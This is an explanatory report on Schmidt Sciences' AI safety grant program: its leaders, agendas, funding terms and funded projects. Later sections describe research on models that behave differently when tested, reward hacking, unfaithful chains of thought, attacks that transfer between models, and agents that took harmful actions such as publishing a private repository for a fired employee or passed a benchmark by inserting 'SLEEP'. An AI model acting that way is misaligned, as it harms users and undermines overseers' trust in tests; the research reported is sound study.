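# Schmidt Sciences' AI Safety Science program: leadership, advisers and grants

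## What is the program, and who runs and advises it?

Schmidt Sciences, the science philanthropy of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, runs the AI Safety Science program, which gives grants to academic and nonprofit researchers for technical research into the risks of advanced AI systems. It announced the program on February 11, 2025, with about $10 million for 27 projects, and has since renamed it Science of Trustworthy AI.

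Schmidt Sciences justified the program in its launch release, *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025), by arguing that existing safety tests were limited, that funding fell far short of what future risks would demand, and that university researchers lacked the resources to contribute much. It therefore offered some of its help in kind, including computing time from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and access to OpenAI's models. The release contains no figure for the funding shortfall.

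Schmidt Sciences has since made the argument more specific. On the current program page, *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI*, it says that today's tests often fail where people most need them: when conditions differ from those of training, when a task runs for a long time, when a model uses tools, and when developers train toward the test. It also gives an economic reason for philanthropy. The leading AI companies do most of the safety research on the largest models, but they have less incentive to fund foundational safety work, which benefits everyone, than to improve their products. By this argument, they could spend heavily on safety and still leave out slow, general research that benefits no single company in particular.

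### Basic concepts

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to produce text, code and actions. Many cost more than $100 million to develop, according to *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences AI Safety*, an article from the Siebel School, the University of Illinois's computing school. Training adjusts a model up to millions of times, each time checking how close its output is to a correct answer. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models. A model becomes an agent when someone gives it tools and leaves it to carry out a task over many steps, such as finding and fixing a software bug.

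Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that produce a score. Throughout its work, the program is concerned with whether a benchmark measures the property it is supposed to measure (construct validity) and whether its score predicts behavior in real use (predictive validity). A model that behaves well because it has recognized that it is being tested may get an excellent score that has little of either kind of validity.

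Misalignment is a gap between what a system reliably steers toward and what its developers or users intended. In the research agenda for its 2026 call, Schmidt Sciences describes two ways misalignment can arise. Developers may train a model on an objective that fails to capture what they want (misspecification). Or many learned behaviors may satisfy the objective during training, and the model may settle on one that goes wrong elsewhere (underspecification). A model that has learned to win users' approval can look just like one that has learned to be helpful until the helpful answer is unwelcome. The agenda defines a model's "goal" by its behavior, which leaves open whether the model contains anything like a plan or only a set of habits.

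Inference-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering, as opposed to during training. Much of it goes into a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. Human overseers can read this reasoning, but it is an open research question whether it reflects what actually produced the answer. The program has funded research on that question.

### Schmidt Sciences and its AI center

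Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Wendy Schmidt founded Schmidt Sciences in 2024. The organization describes itself in the University of Pennsylvania's *Schmidt Sciences to Award $12 Million to Advance Research on Beneficial AI* as bringing together the couple's science-focused efforts. Some of these came from Schmidt Futures, an earlier Schmidt philanthropy. *Stuart Feldman*, a profile from the University of California research institute CITRIS, places Schmidt Sciences at the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation.

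AI is one of Schmidt Sciences' five areas, alongside astrophysics and space, biosciences, climate, and "science systems", which supports researchers across disciplines. The AI group was called the AI and Advanced Computing Institute when the program launched, and still had that name in a March 2026 job advertisement, *Senior Program Scientist, AI and Advanced Computing Institute* (2026). By November 2026, Schmidt Sciences was calling all five areas "Centers" on its home page, *Bold science, deep and continuous collaborations*.

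In another job advertisement from 2026, Schmidt Sciences divides the AI center's work into three parts. "AI for Science" uses AI to speed up discovery. "Beneficial AI" studies AI's wider effects on people, including on jobs and the humanities. The AI Safety Science program belongs to "Science of AI", which aims to understand and control AI systems and to make them more reliable in areas of little commercial interest. "Science of AI" also includes two closely related programs, one on AI agents, which issued a joint call with the safety program in 2026, and a pilot on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model.

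AI2050, also under "Science of AI", is a separate fellowship scheme for individual researchers. In November 2025, 28 fellows shared more than $18 million in awards, according to Oxford Sparks' *Two Oxford researchers selected for a 2025 Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Research Fellowship* (2025). Fellows need not work on safety; one of the two at Oxford, for example, is building an AI system to work alongside historians.

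### The change of name

Schmidt Sciences renamed its "AI Safety Science program" "Science of Trustworthy AI" some time between the end of July and December 2025. Its July 30 announcement that it was joining an international research fund still used the old name (Schmidt Sciences, 2025), but by December a staff page, Schmidt Sciences' *Ryan Gajarawala*, used the new one. Another staff page still had the old name in February 2026. The first call for proposals under the new name opened on February 18 that year, according to Granted AI's *Science of Trustworthy AI RFP*, a listing on a grant-search site.

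Science of Trustworthy AI is the new name of the AI Safety Science program. Its current page includes all 27 of the original projects, and the same text appears at the program's old web address. Grantees also use the new name for awards made under the old one. *Co-Director receives Schmidt Sciences award* (2026), from the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab, describes a $300,000 grant to the lab's co-director Aylin Caliskan as a "2025 Science of Trustworthy AI award".

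On the program page, Schmidt Sciences gives no reason for the name change. In September 2024, before the launch, the organization warned in its draft research agenda, *SAFE-AI* (2024), that "AI safety" is not a well-defined term. This may be why it changed the name, but that is only a guess.

### Who runs it

Five people have had a visible role in running or overseeing the program. The table lists each person's post and the latest date at which Schmidt Sciences' pages confirm it.

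| Person | Post | Latest confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Stuart (Stu) Feldman | President of Schmidt Sciences; also chief scientist at the launch | November 2025 (as president) |
| Mark Greaves | Executive director, AI and Advanced Computing | June 2026 |
| Michael Belinsky | Director, AI and Advanced Computing; program lead at the launch | February 2026 (as director) |
| James Fox | Senior science associate; leads the program | February 2026 |
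| Ryan Gajarawala | Associate; runs AI2050 and supports the program | June 2026 |

Fox is the most recent person Schmidt Sciences has named as the program's leader. According to Schmidt Sciences' *James Fox*, he did his doctorate in technical AI safety at Oxford under Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind and the Oxford computer scientists Michael Wooldridge and Alessandro Abate. Before joining, he was research director of the London Initiative for Safe AI, a center that houses academic, industry and nonprofit safety researchers. His research has mainly been on game theory, causality and reinforcement learning (training by reward). The game theory fits the program's 2026 agenda fairly well, since a good part of the agenda is about how agents might collude or make commitments that other agents can trust.

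Belinsky, whose background is in philanthropy and development finance, was the program lead at the launch. SCAI's *Michael BELINSKY* (2025), a profile on a Singapore government site, covers his work at the Bridgespan Group, where he advised foundations and nonprofits, and at Instiglio, which he co-founded. At Instiglio he led the team that designed India's first impact bond, a contract that ties investors' returns to measured social results. The bond was for primary education. Schmidt Sciences' staff list still included Belinsky as a director in the AI group in February 2026, so Fox may well have taken over the program while Belinsky kept a more senior post above it. Neither the staff list nor Fox's page gives the date of the handover or shows who reports to whom.

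Greaves has headed the whole AI group since February 2024, according to The Org's *Mark Greaves*, and before that he ran Schmidt Futures' AI2050, which had a $125 million commitment. He has spent much of his career managing research programs for the US government. Schmidt Sciences' *Mark Greaves* lists posts at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, then at Vulcan, the company that managed the assets of the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, and then at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. He has a doctorate in philosophy from Stanford.

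Feldman, the president, wrote Make, a tool that programmers use to build software from its source files, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Stuart Feldman*. He is also a former president of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computer scientists. At the launch he described the program as "a movement to energize the scientific community into action", which is an ambitious goal for $10 million.

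Gajarawala, the most junior of the five, announced the program's second call for proposals, on inference-time compute, in March 2025. In *Schmidt Sciences Technical AI Safety RFP on Inference-Time Compute* (2025), he asked applicants to name the most critical safety problem or opportunity created by inference-time compute and say how they would address it. He works mainly on AI2050. He studied electrical engineering and computer science at Harvard and, according to the June 2026 version of *Ryan Gajarawala*, earlier worked on cloud computing at Microsoft.

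There is less evidence about who held these posts in late 2026. The organization's *News and Updates* list, which runs to October 1, 2026, has no item about a change in them. This is mild evidence that the top leadership stayed the same. It is weaker evidence that Fox remained program lead, because the list did not include the earlier change of program lead and might not include another.

### Who advises it

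Schmidt Sciences names no advisory board or individual advisers for the program in its launch release, on the program page or in its 2026 call. It says that experts in academia, industry and nonprofits informed the 2026 agenda and, in the call, it says that external reviewers assess proposals together with its staff. These outsiders therefore have some influence on both the research agenda and the choice of grantees, but because they are unnamed, nobody outside can check whether they have ties to applicants or to AI companies.

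The advisory board named in the July 2025 announcement guides the Alignment Project, not the AI Safety Science program. The Alignment Project is the international fund, led by the UK AI Security Institute, that Schmidt Sciences was joining. The board's members include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Zico Kolter, who both also hold grants from the AI Safety Science program.

Some scientific advice probably comes from inside the organization. The February 2026 staff list includes two visiting AI scientists, Peter Hase and Olawale Salaudeen, but doesn't specify which programs they work on. Salaudeen may contribute to this one, since the 2026 agenda cites a 2025 paper of his when discussing how a test can have construct validity, one of the program's central concerns. *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, Schmidt Sciences' joint call with the AI agents program, credits papers from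 Google DeepMind, the British research funder ARIA and the Cooperative AI Foundation as influences, though this doesn't make any of them advisers.

### Eric Schmidt's views and interests

In the program's launch release, Eric Schmidt said that as AI systems advance there is a risk they will act against human values and interests, but that "this risk is not inevitable". The release also mentions an op-ed he wrote for the *Wall Street Journal* on the need for safety protocols in developing and deploying AI.

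Nine months later, when Schmidt Sciences named its new AI2050 fellows, Eric Schmidt said that "AI is underhyped", especially in its potential to benefit humanity. This is compatible with his earlier statement, because someone who expects AI to become very powerful has reason both to expect large benefits and to worry about losing control of it. Schmidt appears to hold both views. Each remark also suited its occasion, first the launch of a safety program and then an award for beneficial uses of AI, so neither is much evidence of how he would weigh safety against speed if he had to choose.

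Schmidt's financial interests matter to the program because its grantees test commercial models, and a founder with a stake in a company that makes such models could gain or lose from the results. The launch release, program page and 2026 call do not describe his AI investments or any role for him in choosing the program's grants. By contrast, he conceived AI2050 and co-chairs it with James Manyika, according to MIT News' *MIT affiliates named 2025 Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Fellows* (2025).

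## How does the program decide what and whom to fund?

Schmidt Sciences has run three funding rounds of its own under the program. The first produced the 27 projects of February 2025, the second, in spring 2025, dealt with inference-time compute, and the third, which has the largest awards, opened in 2026. For the first round, the organization published a research agenda but apparently didn't explain how it chose among researchers. For the two later rounds, it also published rules and selection criteria.

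### The SAFE-AI agenda and the first 27 projects

The agenda for the first round was *SAFE-AI* (Safety Assurance through Fundamental Science in Emerging AI), a five-page draft from September 2024. In it, Schmidt Sciences argued that researchers were producing plenty of benchmarks, but that new models quickly outgrew them and the scientific basis for any given one was rarely clear. It therefore asked how researchers can design benchmarks from an understanding of how AI systems learn and operate, and how they can keep their methods from going out of date as fast as the technology changes.

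Under these it listed nine narrower questions in three groups. One group was about assurance, meaning grounds for confidence that a model has a particular property. Schmidt Sciences asked whether statistics or metrology (the science of measurement) could quantify that confidence. It also asked how developers should set the thresholds they use when testing a model's capabilities, which it said they were setting only by intuition. Another concern was contamination, which arises because a model trains on so much text that the test questions may be included, so a good score may only show that the model remembers the answers.

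Another group was about generalizability, or whether a test result applies to models other than the one tested. This matters a great deal to university researchers because they can experiment more freely on small or openly available models than on the largest commercial ones. The same problem comes up with groups of agents, since a proof that one agent is safe may be little help in predicting what twenty of them will do together.

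The remaining group was about testing frameworks. Schmidt Sciences thought AI systems were too large and varied to test adequately by hand, so it wanted to automate testing. Agents would need a sandbox, a closed environment realistic enough to stand in for the open internet, where they could do almost anything without causing harm. Automated tests also tend to use one model to grade another, and the grader may be biased or easily fooled by a model trained against it.

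Alongside this basic research, the draft had a more applied track for building benchmarks. These would cover weaknesses, such as inaccuracy and poor protection of private information, that were keeping language models out of industries like education and healthcare.

Schmidt Sciences also listed five kinds of work it would not fund:

- **Red-teaming**, in which people or programs attack a model to find its weaknesses. It regarded this as good engineering rather than basic science.
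- **Ethics, policy and governance research.** It called these hugely important and left them to separate grantmaking, by itself and others.
- **Conventional formal verification**, the use of mathematical proof to show that a system meets a specification. It doubted that such proofs could yet establish anything interesting about the largest models, and the British funder ARIA was planning to pay for this work anyway. It made an exception for certified robustness, a narrower kind of guarantee.
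- **New methods for making models safer**, such as better fine-tuning. It expected some of these to come out of the research regardless, and to matter more in later stages of the program.
- **Catastrophic risk.** This included chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) capabilities, cybersecurity capabilities, and models that spread copies of themselves or acquire resources. It gave no reason.

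These limits were fairly loose in practice. According to the Siebel School, one of the 27 projects involves creating benchmarks for the cybersecurity capabilities of AI agents, and another uses "advanced red teaming algorithms" to evaluate AI systems automatically. Both are close to subjects on the list of exclusions. Schmidt Sciences had said it expected to revise the draft regularly, so it may have changed its mind between September and February, or it may have decided that a good benchmark was worth having even on an excluded subject.

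It is harder to establish how the program picked the 27. Schmidt Sciences' launch release announced their "selection" without describing it, and the universities add little. *Data Science Spotlight* (2025), from Ohio State's data analytics institute (TDAI), calls the program "highly competitive" and says that Schmidt Sciences selected the computer scientist Huan Sun. Carnegie Mellon University's *Kolter Joins New $10M AI Safety Science Program* covers Zico Kolter's project but, like the Siebel School's article, does not explain how he came to apply.

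The few clues available would fit either a round by invitation or an open call that got little publicity. The SAFE-AI draft contains advice to "proposers", so researchers presumably wrote proposals. The launch release promised "additional calls for proposals", which suggests that there had already been one. Schmidt Sciences' *FAQs*, which cover all its programs, say that it seeks out grant opportunities itself and does not accept unsolicited proposals. Outsiders can't judge how competitive the selection was without knowing the number of applicants or the criteria.

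### The 2025 call on inference-time compute

Schmidt Sciences opened its next round on March 13, 2025, and this time made the rules public. *Safety in the Inference-Time Compute Paradigm* (2025) centers on the single question that Gajarawala publicized, about the most critical safety problem or opportunity in the field. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were new, and Schmidt Sciences expected them to fail in new ways. It offered examples of research topics, including the faithfulness of chains of thought, but said that these should not constrain anyone, in effect asking researchers to set the agenda for a new subject.

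By April 30, applicants had to submit an estimated budget and no more than 500 words on the problem, their approach and what the field would learn. Schmidt Sciences would then invite some of them to write full proposals, and invited teams could describe the staff and infrastructure that would let them start quickly. Projects could cost up to $500,000 and had 12 to 18 months to deliver. Many awards may have been well below the maximum. *Event Recap* (2026), from Ohio State's TDAI, mentions one award of $92,364 for work on safety at inference time and another of $500,000 for Sun's team.

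Schmidt Sciences published five criteria for this round: fit with the call, fit with the basic-research half of SAFE-AI, likelihood of advancing AI safety, novelty, and the applicant's track record. The last criterion favors established researchers. The short first stage helps newcomers a little, because they risk a day or two of writing instead of a month.

The call also relaxed two exclusions in the SAFE-AI draft. Schmidt Sciences now welcomed "targeted interventions that actively enhance model safety", which the draft had postponed to a later stage. It also excluded research on catastrophic risk only if that research was unrelated to inference-time compute.

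### The 2026 call

In its 2026 call, Schmidt Sciences sought bigger projects and offered one- to three-year awards in two tiers. Tier 1 awards went up to $1 million. Tier 2 awards ranged from $1 million to $5 million or more, with the upper end at least ten times the 2025 maximum. Applicants could apply to both tiers, but Schmidt Sciences said it was most interested in ambitious Tier 2 proposals that could "change what the field believes is possible". Applications were due May 17, with decisions expected in the summer.

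The call had three aims:

1. Explain and forecast misalignment, in particular why models that have been through safety training still learn goals that fail under pressure or in new conditions.
2. Develop measurements that hold up outside the laboratory, and interventions that control what a model learns and not only what it says.
3. Oversee systems whose abilities exceed those of their human supervisors, and deal with the risks that arise when many AI systems interact.

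Schmidt Sciences and its external reviewers were to judge proposals on six criteria: fit with the agenda, scientific rigor, potential impact, feasibility, the team's expertise, and cost-effectiveness. For impact, applicants had to argue that their work would both advance the science and meaningfully reduce risks from frontier systems. Both tiers had the same criteria, with a higher bar for Tier 2. Schmidt Sciences published no weights for the criteria, so it is unclear how far a strong idea could make up for a high budget.

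Track record was no longer a separate criterion. Reviewers were instead to consider whether the team had the right skills and enough time. For Tier 2, they were to give priority to projects that were demonstrably a main focus for the lead investigator, which should make it harder for a famous professor to put their name on several large proposals without working on them. Schmidt Sciences' *Science of Trustworthy AI Program Frequently Asked Questions*, the guide for applicants to this call, adds that junior faculty could compete and that the program would not accept letters of support.

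The call also listed common reasons why proposals fail, which is probably the best guide to what reviewers care about. Some proposals lack a core focus, and some promise to "explore" a subject without naming any experiments, analyses or baselines. Others do not explain what would happen if the project succeeded or what anyone would learn if it failed. Others offer a new benchmark or tool with no credible argument that it is valid.

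In its general FAQs, Schmidt Sciences says that it reviews thousands of proposals a year and may use privacy-preserving AI tools to support their "administration, analysis, and evaluation". It does not say which programs use these tools. It also limits each investigator to two new proposals per call in a calendar year, to avoid receiving more than it can handle, but the 2026 call allowed more than one proposal in each tier and stated no maximum.

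### What makes a safety test valid

A validity argument has to rule out flaws like the one in this invented example. A developer wants to test whether a medical chatbot will say so when it has no reliable information about the safe dose of a drug. The developer writes 100 multiple-choice questions about obscure drugs, and the right answer is always "Ask a pharmacist". A model can get full marks by picking whichever option contains the word "pharmacist", so the test has no construct validity, meaning that it doesn't measure the behaviour it was written to measure.

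Now a hospital starts using the chatbot. Nurses type questions in their own words, with no options to choose from, and the chatbot invents doses just as often as models that failed the test. So the score also lacks predictive validity, because the hospital can't use it to predict how the chatbot will behave on the ward.

The developer could have reworded or removed the options to see whether the score depended on one word. The developer could also have compared several models' scores with their error rates in actual use to see whether the test predicted those errors.

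*The Science of Trustworthy AI*, the Schmidt Sciences research agenda behind the 2026 call, also requires that a test stay informative after developers start training models to pass it. Among its open questions, it lists how to get useful measurements from models that can detect a test.

### How the agenda changed between 2024 and 2026

The table sets the September 2024 draft beside the 2026 agenda.

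| Subject | 2024 draft | 2026 agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and benchmarks | The main subject | Half of the second aim, with explicit standards of validity |
| Interventions on what models learn | Out of scope, though expected as a by-product | In scope |
| Oversight of systems beyond human ability | Not mentioned | In scope |
| Interacting agents | One of nine questions | Half of the third aim |
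| Red-teaming | Out of scope | Out of scope if ad hoc and unconnected to the science of robustness |
| Policy and governance | Out of scope | Out of scope |
| Conventional formal verification | Out of scope | Not on the list of exclusions |
| Interpretability | Not mentioned | Out of scope if it is the whole project; a separate program funds it |
| Catastrophic risk | Out of scope | Only some hazardous tests out of scope |

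In 2024 the program focused mainly on measuring AI systems. By 2026 it also covered changing and controlling them. Schmidt Sciences had planned part of this expansion, saying in the draft that ways of reducing risk would become relevant later. But the 2026 scope excludes filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs, which fits the program's emphasis on what the model itself has learned.

The clearest addition is oversight of systems beyond human ability. Supervising a model is much harder when nobody available can tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one. Researchers are looking for ways a weaker supervisor can still give a stronger system reliable feedback, for example by splitting a hard task into parts that are easier to check. Schmidt Sciences says that most of this work has been theoretical, and that models are now capable enough for researchers to study oversight by experiment.

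It is less clear whether the program will fund work on catastrophic risk. The program has dropped its blanket exclusion of 2024, and in this area now excludes only direct tests for CBRN capabilities, or for a model's ability to replicate and sustain itself, that require security clearance or access to dangerous materials. The 2026 agenda also includes questions that bear on catastrophe, such as how to estimate the chance of rare but serious failures, and whether several agents could combine into a dangerous capability that none of them has alone. But it does not name catastrophic risk as a subject the program wants to fund. A study of how much help models give to would-be makers of biological weapons might qualify if it needed no clearance and no pathogens, but the wording is ambiguous. Formal verification is also absent from the list of exclusions, but that does not mean the program is inviting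 proposals on it.

### How the program pays

Schmidt Sciences usually pays for a project through a series of one-year gifts. According to its applicants' guide, a gift requires only a simple letter, whereas a grant requires an agreement that both sides sign, with clauses on matters such as intellectual property and governing law. Schmidt Sciences prefers gifts because they involve less paperwork and let it adapt the terms quickly, though it will discuss a grant if a gift would make more work for the university. In its guide to the later joint call on multi-agent safety, Schmidt Sciences says it typically does not seek ownership of what researchers invent.

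Later years of funding "are not assured". Each renewal depends on how well the project is meeting the goals in its proposal, judged from the team's yearly report on its progress and spending.

Indirect costs, which are a university's overheads for things like buildings and administration, may take up no more than 10 percent of the award. Under the organization's general policy, an award covers them only if the agreement expressly allows it.

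If a university won $1 million over three years, divided evenly, it would receive about $333,000 under the first letter, of which at most about $33,000 could go to overheads. The other $667,000 would be expected but not promised. Over the whole project, the university could spend up to $100,000 on overheads and would have to spend the rest on research. Any partner universities would have to share that $100,000, because the limit applies to the entire project.

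The US government pays considerably more for indirect costs, averaging between 35 and 45 percent on top of direct costs, according to ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank. Even this covers only part of what universities spend. At those rates, $900,000 of research would bring in roughly $315,000 to $405,000 for indirect costs, which is $215,000 to $305,000 more than the Schmidt award provides. Some universities have negotiated federal rates above 50 percent. The University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign, which hosts two of the first-round projects, has a rate of 58.6 percent, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP).

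The real gap may be smaller, because the program lets teams charge staff salaries, equipment and cloud computing directly to the award, and can also supply computing time and software engineers. According to its guide, an award can cover a project's entire cost without co-funding. That is true of the research costs, but a university whose overheads exceed 10 percent still has to cover part of them itself.

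Yearly renewal mostly causes trouble with hiring. A postdoctoral researcher who moves to another country for a three-year project will want a three-year contract, but after the first letter the university has money for only one year. The university can offer a shorter contract or bear the risk itself. Schmidt Sciences allows exceptions where the law or a university's own policy requires the full sum in advance, and gives French law as an example. If a university shows evidence of such a rule, Schmidt Sciences will consider paying several years up front for particular postdocs or other critical scientific roles. It may also pay early where local law requires it. A university that only prefers the security does not appear to qualify. Extensions for projects that run late are possible but not guaranteed.

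Some applicants have evidently objected to yearly funding. The guide includes a question about whether a university that receives one-year gifts could offer its postdocs only one-year contracts, and another about what to tell foreign partners for whom yearly funding is a barrier. Schmidt Sciences replies that the model has worked "in most cases" and that its flexibility benefits both parties. The flexibility helps a team whose plans change, but it helps the funder more, since only the funder can decide not to renew. The model is also slightly at odds with the call for ambitious research, because a team that has to show progress every twelve months has a reason to choose goals it can reach in that time.

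Schmidt Sciences' 10 percent limit on overheads seems to have drawn little published criticism, and it is not unusual. A list of funders' rules from Carnegie Mellon University gives the same maximum for Gates Foundation grants to US universities in education and life sciences, 20 percent for the Ford Foundation and zero for the Grable Foundation. Critics have instead objected to the general practice. The Heritage Foundation (2022), a conservative think tank, argues that federal taxpayers end up subsidizing the overheads of billionaires' foundations. The strength of this argument depends on whether an extra project adds to a university's overheads. A low-overhead gift costs the public very little if the building and the administrators would be there anyway, but if the project needs more of either, someone else has to pay for them.

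Several federal agencies have tried to limit their payments for indirect costs to 15 percent. AIP reports that the National Institutes of Health, when announcing its limit, pointed out that universities already accept much lower rates from private foundations. Accepting a Schmidt award on these terms therefore makes it slightly harder for a university to defend its federal rate. Schmidt Sciences defends yearly gifts at some length, but says only that the 10 percent limit is its policy.

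## What has the program funded, and what have the projects found?

Schmidt Sciences lists 47 funded projects on its program page, 27 from the first round and 20 from the round on inference-time compute. Dividing the first round's $10 million by 27 gives an average of about $370,000 per project, but universities have reported awards of $92,364, $300,000 and $500,000. The second round has no published total, but if Schmidt Sciences kept to its limit of $500,000 per project, the 20 awards came to no more than $10 million.

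Schmidt Sciences lists only the titles of these projects on its program page, without researchers, grant amounts or descriptions. The table sorts the projects by subject and shortens many of the titles. Several projects would fit in more than one row.

| Subject | First round | Inference-time compute |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks, contamination and capabilities | BenchCraft; Benchmarks for AI Agents and Cybersecurity; What Counts as Contamination?; Interpretability to Detect Test Set Contamination; Meta-analysis of LM Capabilities; Tests of Compositional Generalization; Beyond Simple Scaling; Deception & Misinformation | Evaluating Preparedness via Model Organism Spectrum; Hawthorne Effects in Large Reasoning Models |
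| Safety and reliability of agents | Five Nines of Reliability for AI Agents; OpenAgentSafety; Long-Term Safety Behavior of Agents; Scoring of Agent Alignment; Software Engineering Agents; Multimodal Computer-Use Agents | RL-Enabled Goal-Directed Agents; INSPECT (robotics) |
| Interacting agents | Dynamic Islands of Trust; Dynamic Games; Evolutionary Multi-Agent Systems; Privacy Risks in Multi-Agent Systems; Multiagent-Based T&E Environment Construction | None |
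| Assurance and stress testing | Conformal Safety Assurance Framework; Formal Verification of Software; Adaptive Stress Testing | Safely Confident Reasoning |
| Attacks, defenses and control | Adversarial Transfer Across AI Models; Formalizing Prompt Injection Defenses; LLM-Derived Guardrail; Mechanistic Cognitive Alignment | Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder; Causally Grounded Intervention; Preventing Reward Hacking; Reasoning with Foresight; Utility Engineering and Moral Scaffolding; Alignment through Interaction and Feedback |
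| Written reasoning | None | Faithfulness via Code Execution; Latent Chain-of-Thought Reasoning; Legibility of Reasoning; Motivated Reasoning; Faithfulness in Chains of Thought; Chain-of-Thought Monitoring |
| Unlearning | Tracing and Eliminating Harmful Capabilities | Test-Time Unlearning of Sensitive Knowledge |
| General risks and limits | None | Emerging Risks from Inference-Time Compute; Fundamental Limitations of Test Time Compute |

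Some of the titles use technical terms. Conformal methods are statistical techniques that, under certain assumptions, guarantee a limit on how often a system will be wrong. A Hawthorne effect is a change in behavior caused by knowing one is being observed, which would spoil a safety test.

Eight of the first-round projects mainly measure what models can do, as one would expect from the SAFE-AI agenda, compared with only two of the 20 second-round projects. Twelve of the second-round projects study a model's written reasoning or try to control its behavior, and none is mainly about groups of agents.

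### The best-documented grants

At the launch, Schmidt Sciences named three grantees without matching them to projects: Yoshua Bengio of Mila, an AI institute in Quebec; Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University; and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton. Bengio's project is almost certainly the guardrail, because its full title describes it as a step toward a "Cautious Scientist AI". Scientist AI is Bengio's idea for a system that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals of its own. Neither the launch release nor the program page explains how the guardrail would work, but it would presumably check a more capable model and block whatever looked too risky.

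Kolter is studying why attacks developed for one AI model also work on others, according to Carnegie Mellon University. An attacker can therefore develop an attack on a model that anyone can download and then use it on a commercial one. Research from 2023 showed how to get around the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard. Knowing why attacks carry over could help researchers judge whether developers can fix the problem one model at a time.

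Two of the inference-time grants address the gap between the reasons a model gives for its answer and the real causes of that answer. Aylin Caliskan's $300,000 project at the University of Washington is about motivated reasoning, which in people means settling on a conclusion and then finding reasons for it. The Tech Policy Lab says she will investigate when, why and how language models do something similar. Vasilis Syrgkanis of Stanford and Andrew Ilyas of Carnegie Mellon want to make chains of thought more trustworthy explanations, according to Stanford MS&E's *Vasilis Syrgkanis receives Schmidt Sciences Science of Trustworthy AI award*.

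Sijia Liu of Michigan State University leads a project on removing sensitive knowledge from a model's reasoning as well as its answers. He is working with Atlas Wang of the University of Texas at Austin and Huan Zhang of the University of Illinois, according to UT Austin ECE's *Wang Receives Science of Trustworthy AI Grant*.

An earlier paper from Liu's group, which credits other funders, shows why this is difficult. *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) studies "unlearning", or removing particular knowledge from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. One standard method changes the model so that text on a forbidden subject produces random internal signals, while other text produces much the same signals as before. When the team applied this method to a small reasoning model, its score on multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge fell from 62%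 to 31%, not far above guessing. But about 20% of its chains of thought still contained relevant information, and some pointed to the right answer.

The team then also scrambled the signals produced by the reasoning. This cut the leaks to about 1%, but the model's scores on three math and science tests fell to zero. Adding a penalty for changing the model's internal signals on worked math problems restored nearly all of its reasoning ability without bringing back the leaks. The team did not test whether an attacker could recover the knowledge or whether further training would bring it back. The new project may use a different method, since its title on the program page mentions "test-time" unlearning, which suggests intervening while the model is answering.

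### Projects close to the first round's exclusions

According to the Siebel School, Daniel Kang's cybersecurity project at Illinois will assess how well AI agents can carry out complex cyberattacks, so it conflicts with the exclusions in the SAFE-AI draft. The best argument for funding it anyway is that measuring this capability accurately is a hard scientific problem.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin, Kang and others, 2025) shows how hard it is to build a rigorous benchmark for AI agents. The paper credits Open Philanthropy, not Schmidt Sciences. It describes a flaw in CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit real weaknesses in websites. In one kind of attack, the attacker makes a database pause and works out hidden information from the delay. CVE-Bench counted this attack as successful if the command SLEEP appeared in the database's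 log, so agents could pass by putting SLEEP anywhere in a query, even if the database never paused. This flaw inflated their success rate by 32.5 percentage points.

Bo Li's project, also at Illinois, is easier to reconcile with the exclusions because it studies evaluation itself, the main subject of the first round. Li will use automated red-teaming to investigate how much model access evaluators need for different levels of testing.

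Other projects may be further from the draft's exclusions than their titles suggest. The draft's doubts about formal verification concerned the largest AI models, whereas "Formal Verification of Software" could be about proving that ordinary programs work correctly, perhaps including programs written by AI. "Tracing and Eliminating Harmful Capabilities Across Model Generations" could involve a new method for making models safer, which the draft excluded, but tracing how capabilities pass from one model to the next would be basic research. Neither project has a public description.

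### What the researchers have found

It is often hard to tell which results the program paid for. The acknowledgements of *SoSBench* (2025), a benchmark for safety in six scientific fields, list "Schmidt Science" and eight other funders but do not mention the program. Three other papers have closer ties to it.

The clearest case is *OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025), whose researchers credit the program by name, along with the US defense research agency DARPA. The paper studies how often AI agents do something harmful when they have real tools and must deal with several people. The team, mostly from Carnegie Mellon, gave each agent a browser, files, a command line and a chat tool inside a sealed environment with copies of workplace websites. Some tasks included simulated colleagues or customers who might try to manipulate the agent. The researchers wrote 80 tasks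 by hand, used GPT-4o to create variations, and checked all 356 resulting tasks.

They then scored seven models, using a program to check for damage to files, databases and websites, and another language model, GPT-4.1, to review the agents' reasoning and actions. GPT-4.1 rated the agents' behavior unsafe in 49% (Claude Sonnet 4) to 73% (o3-mini) of the tasks in which they reached the risky step. Several models, for example, made a private code repository public because a fired employee asked them to.

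Claude Sonnet 3.7 behaved unsafely more often when the user meant no harm (86% of tasks) than when the user was malicious (30%). It seems to have learned to refuse obviously bad requests but not to notice danger in ordinary ones.

The exact percentages are much less certain than the general problem. Agents failed before they reached the risky step in roughly 35 to 49% of tasks, so each model's rate covers a different set of tasks. Human experts who reviewed 100 of GPT-4o's attempts labeled 72% unsafe, while GPT-4.1 labeled 36% unsafe, so Vijayvargiya and colleagues treat their rates as lower bounds. The ranking of the models could also change if GPT-4.1 misses more unsafe behavior in some models than in others. And because the researchers built a hazard into every task, the results don't measure how often agents cause harm in everyday work.

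Narayanan's group at Princeton studied whether AI agents become more reliable as they become more capable. The resulting paper, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), credits Schmidt Sciences and four other funders. The topic fits the project "Five Nines of Reliability for AI Agents" (five nines means 99.999%), but neither the paper nor Schmidt Sciences explicitly links the two.

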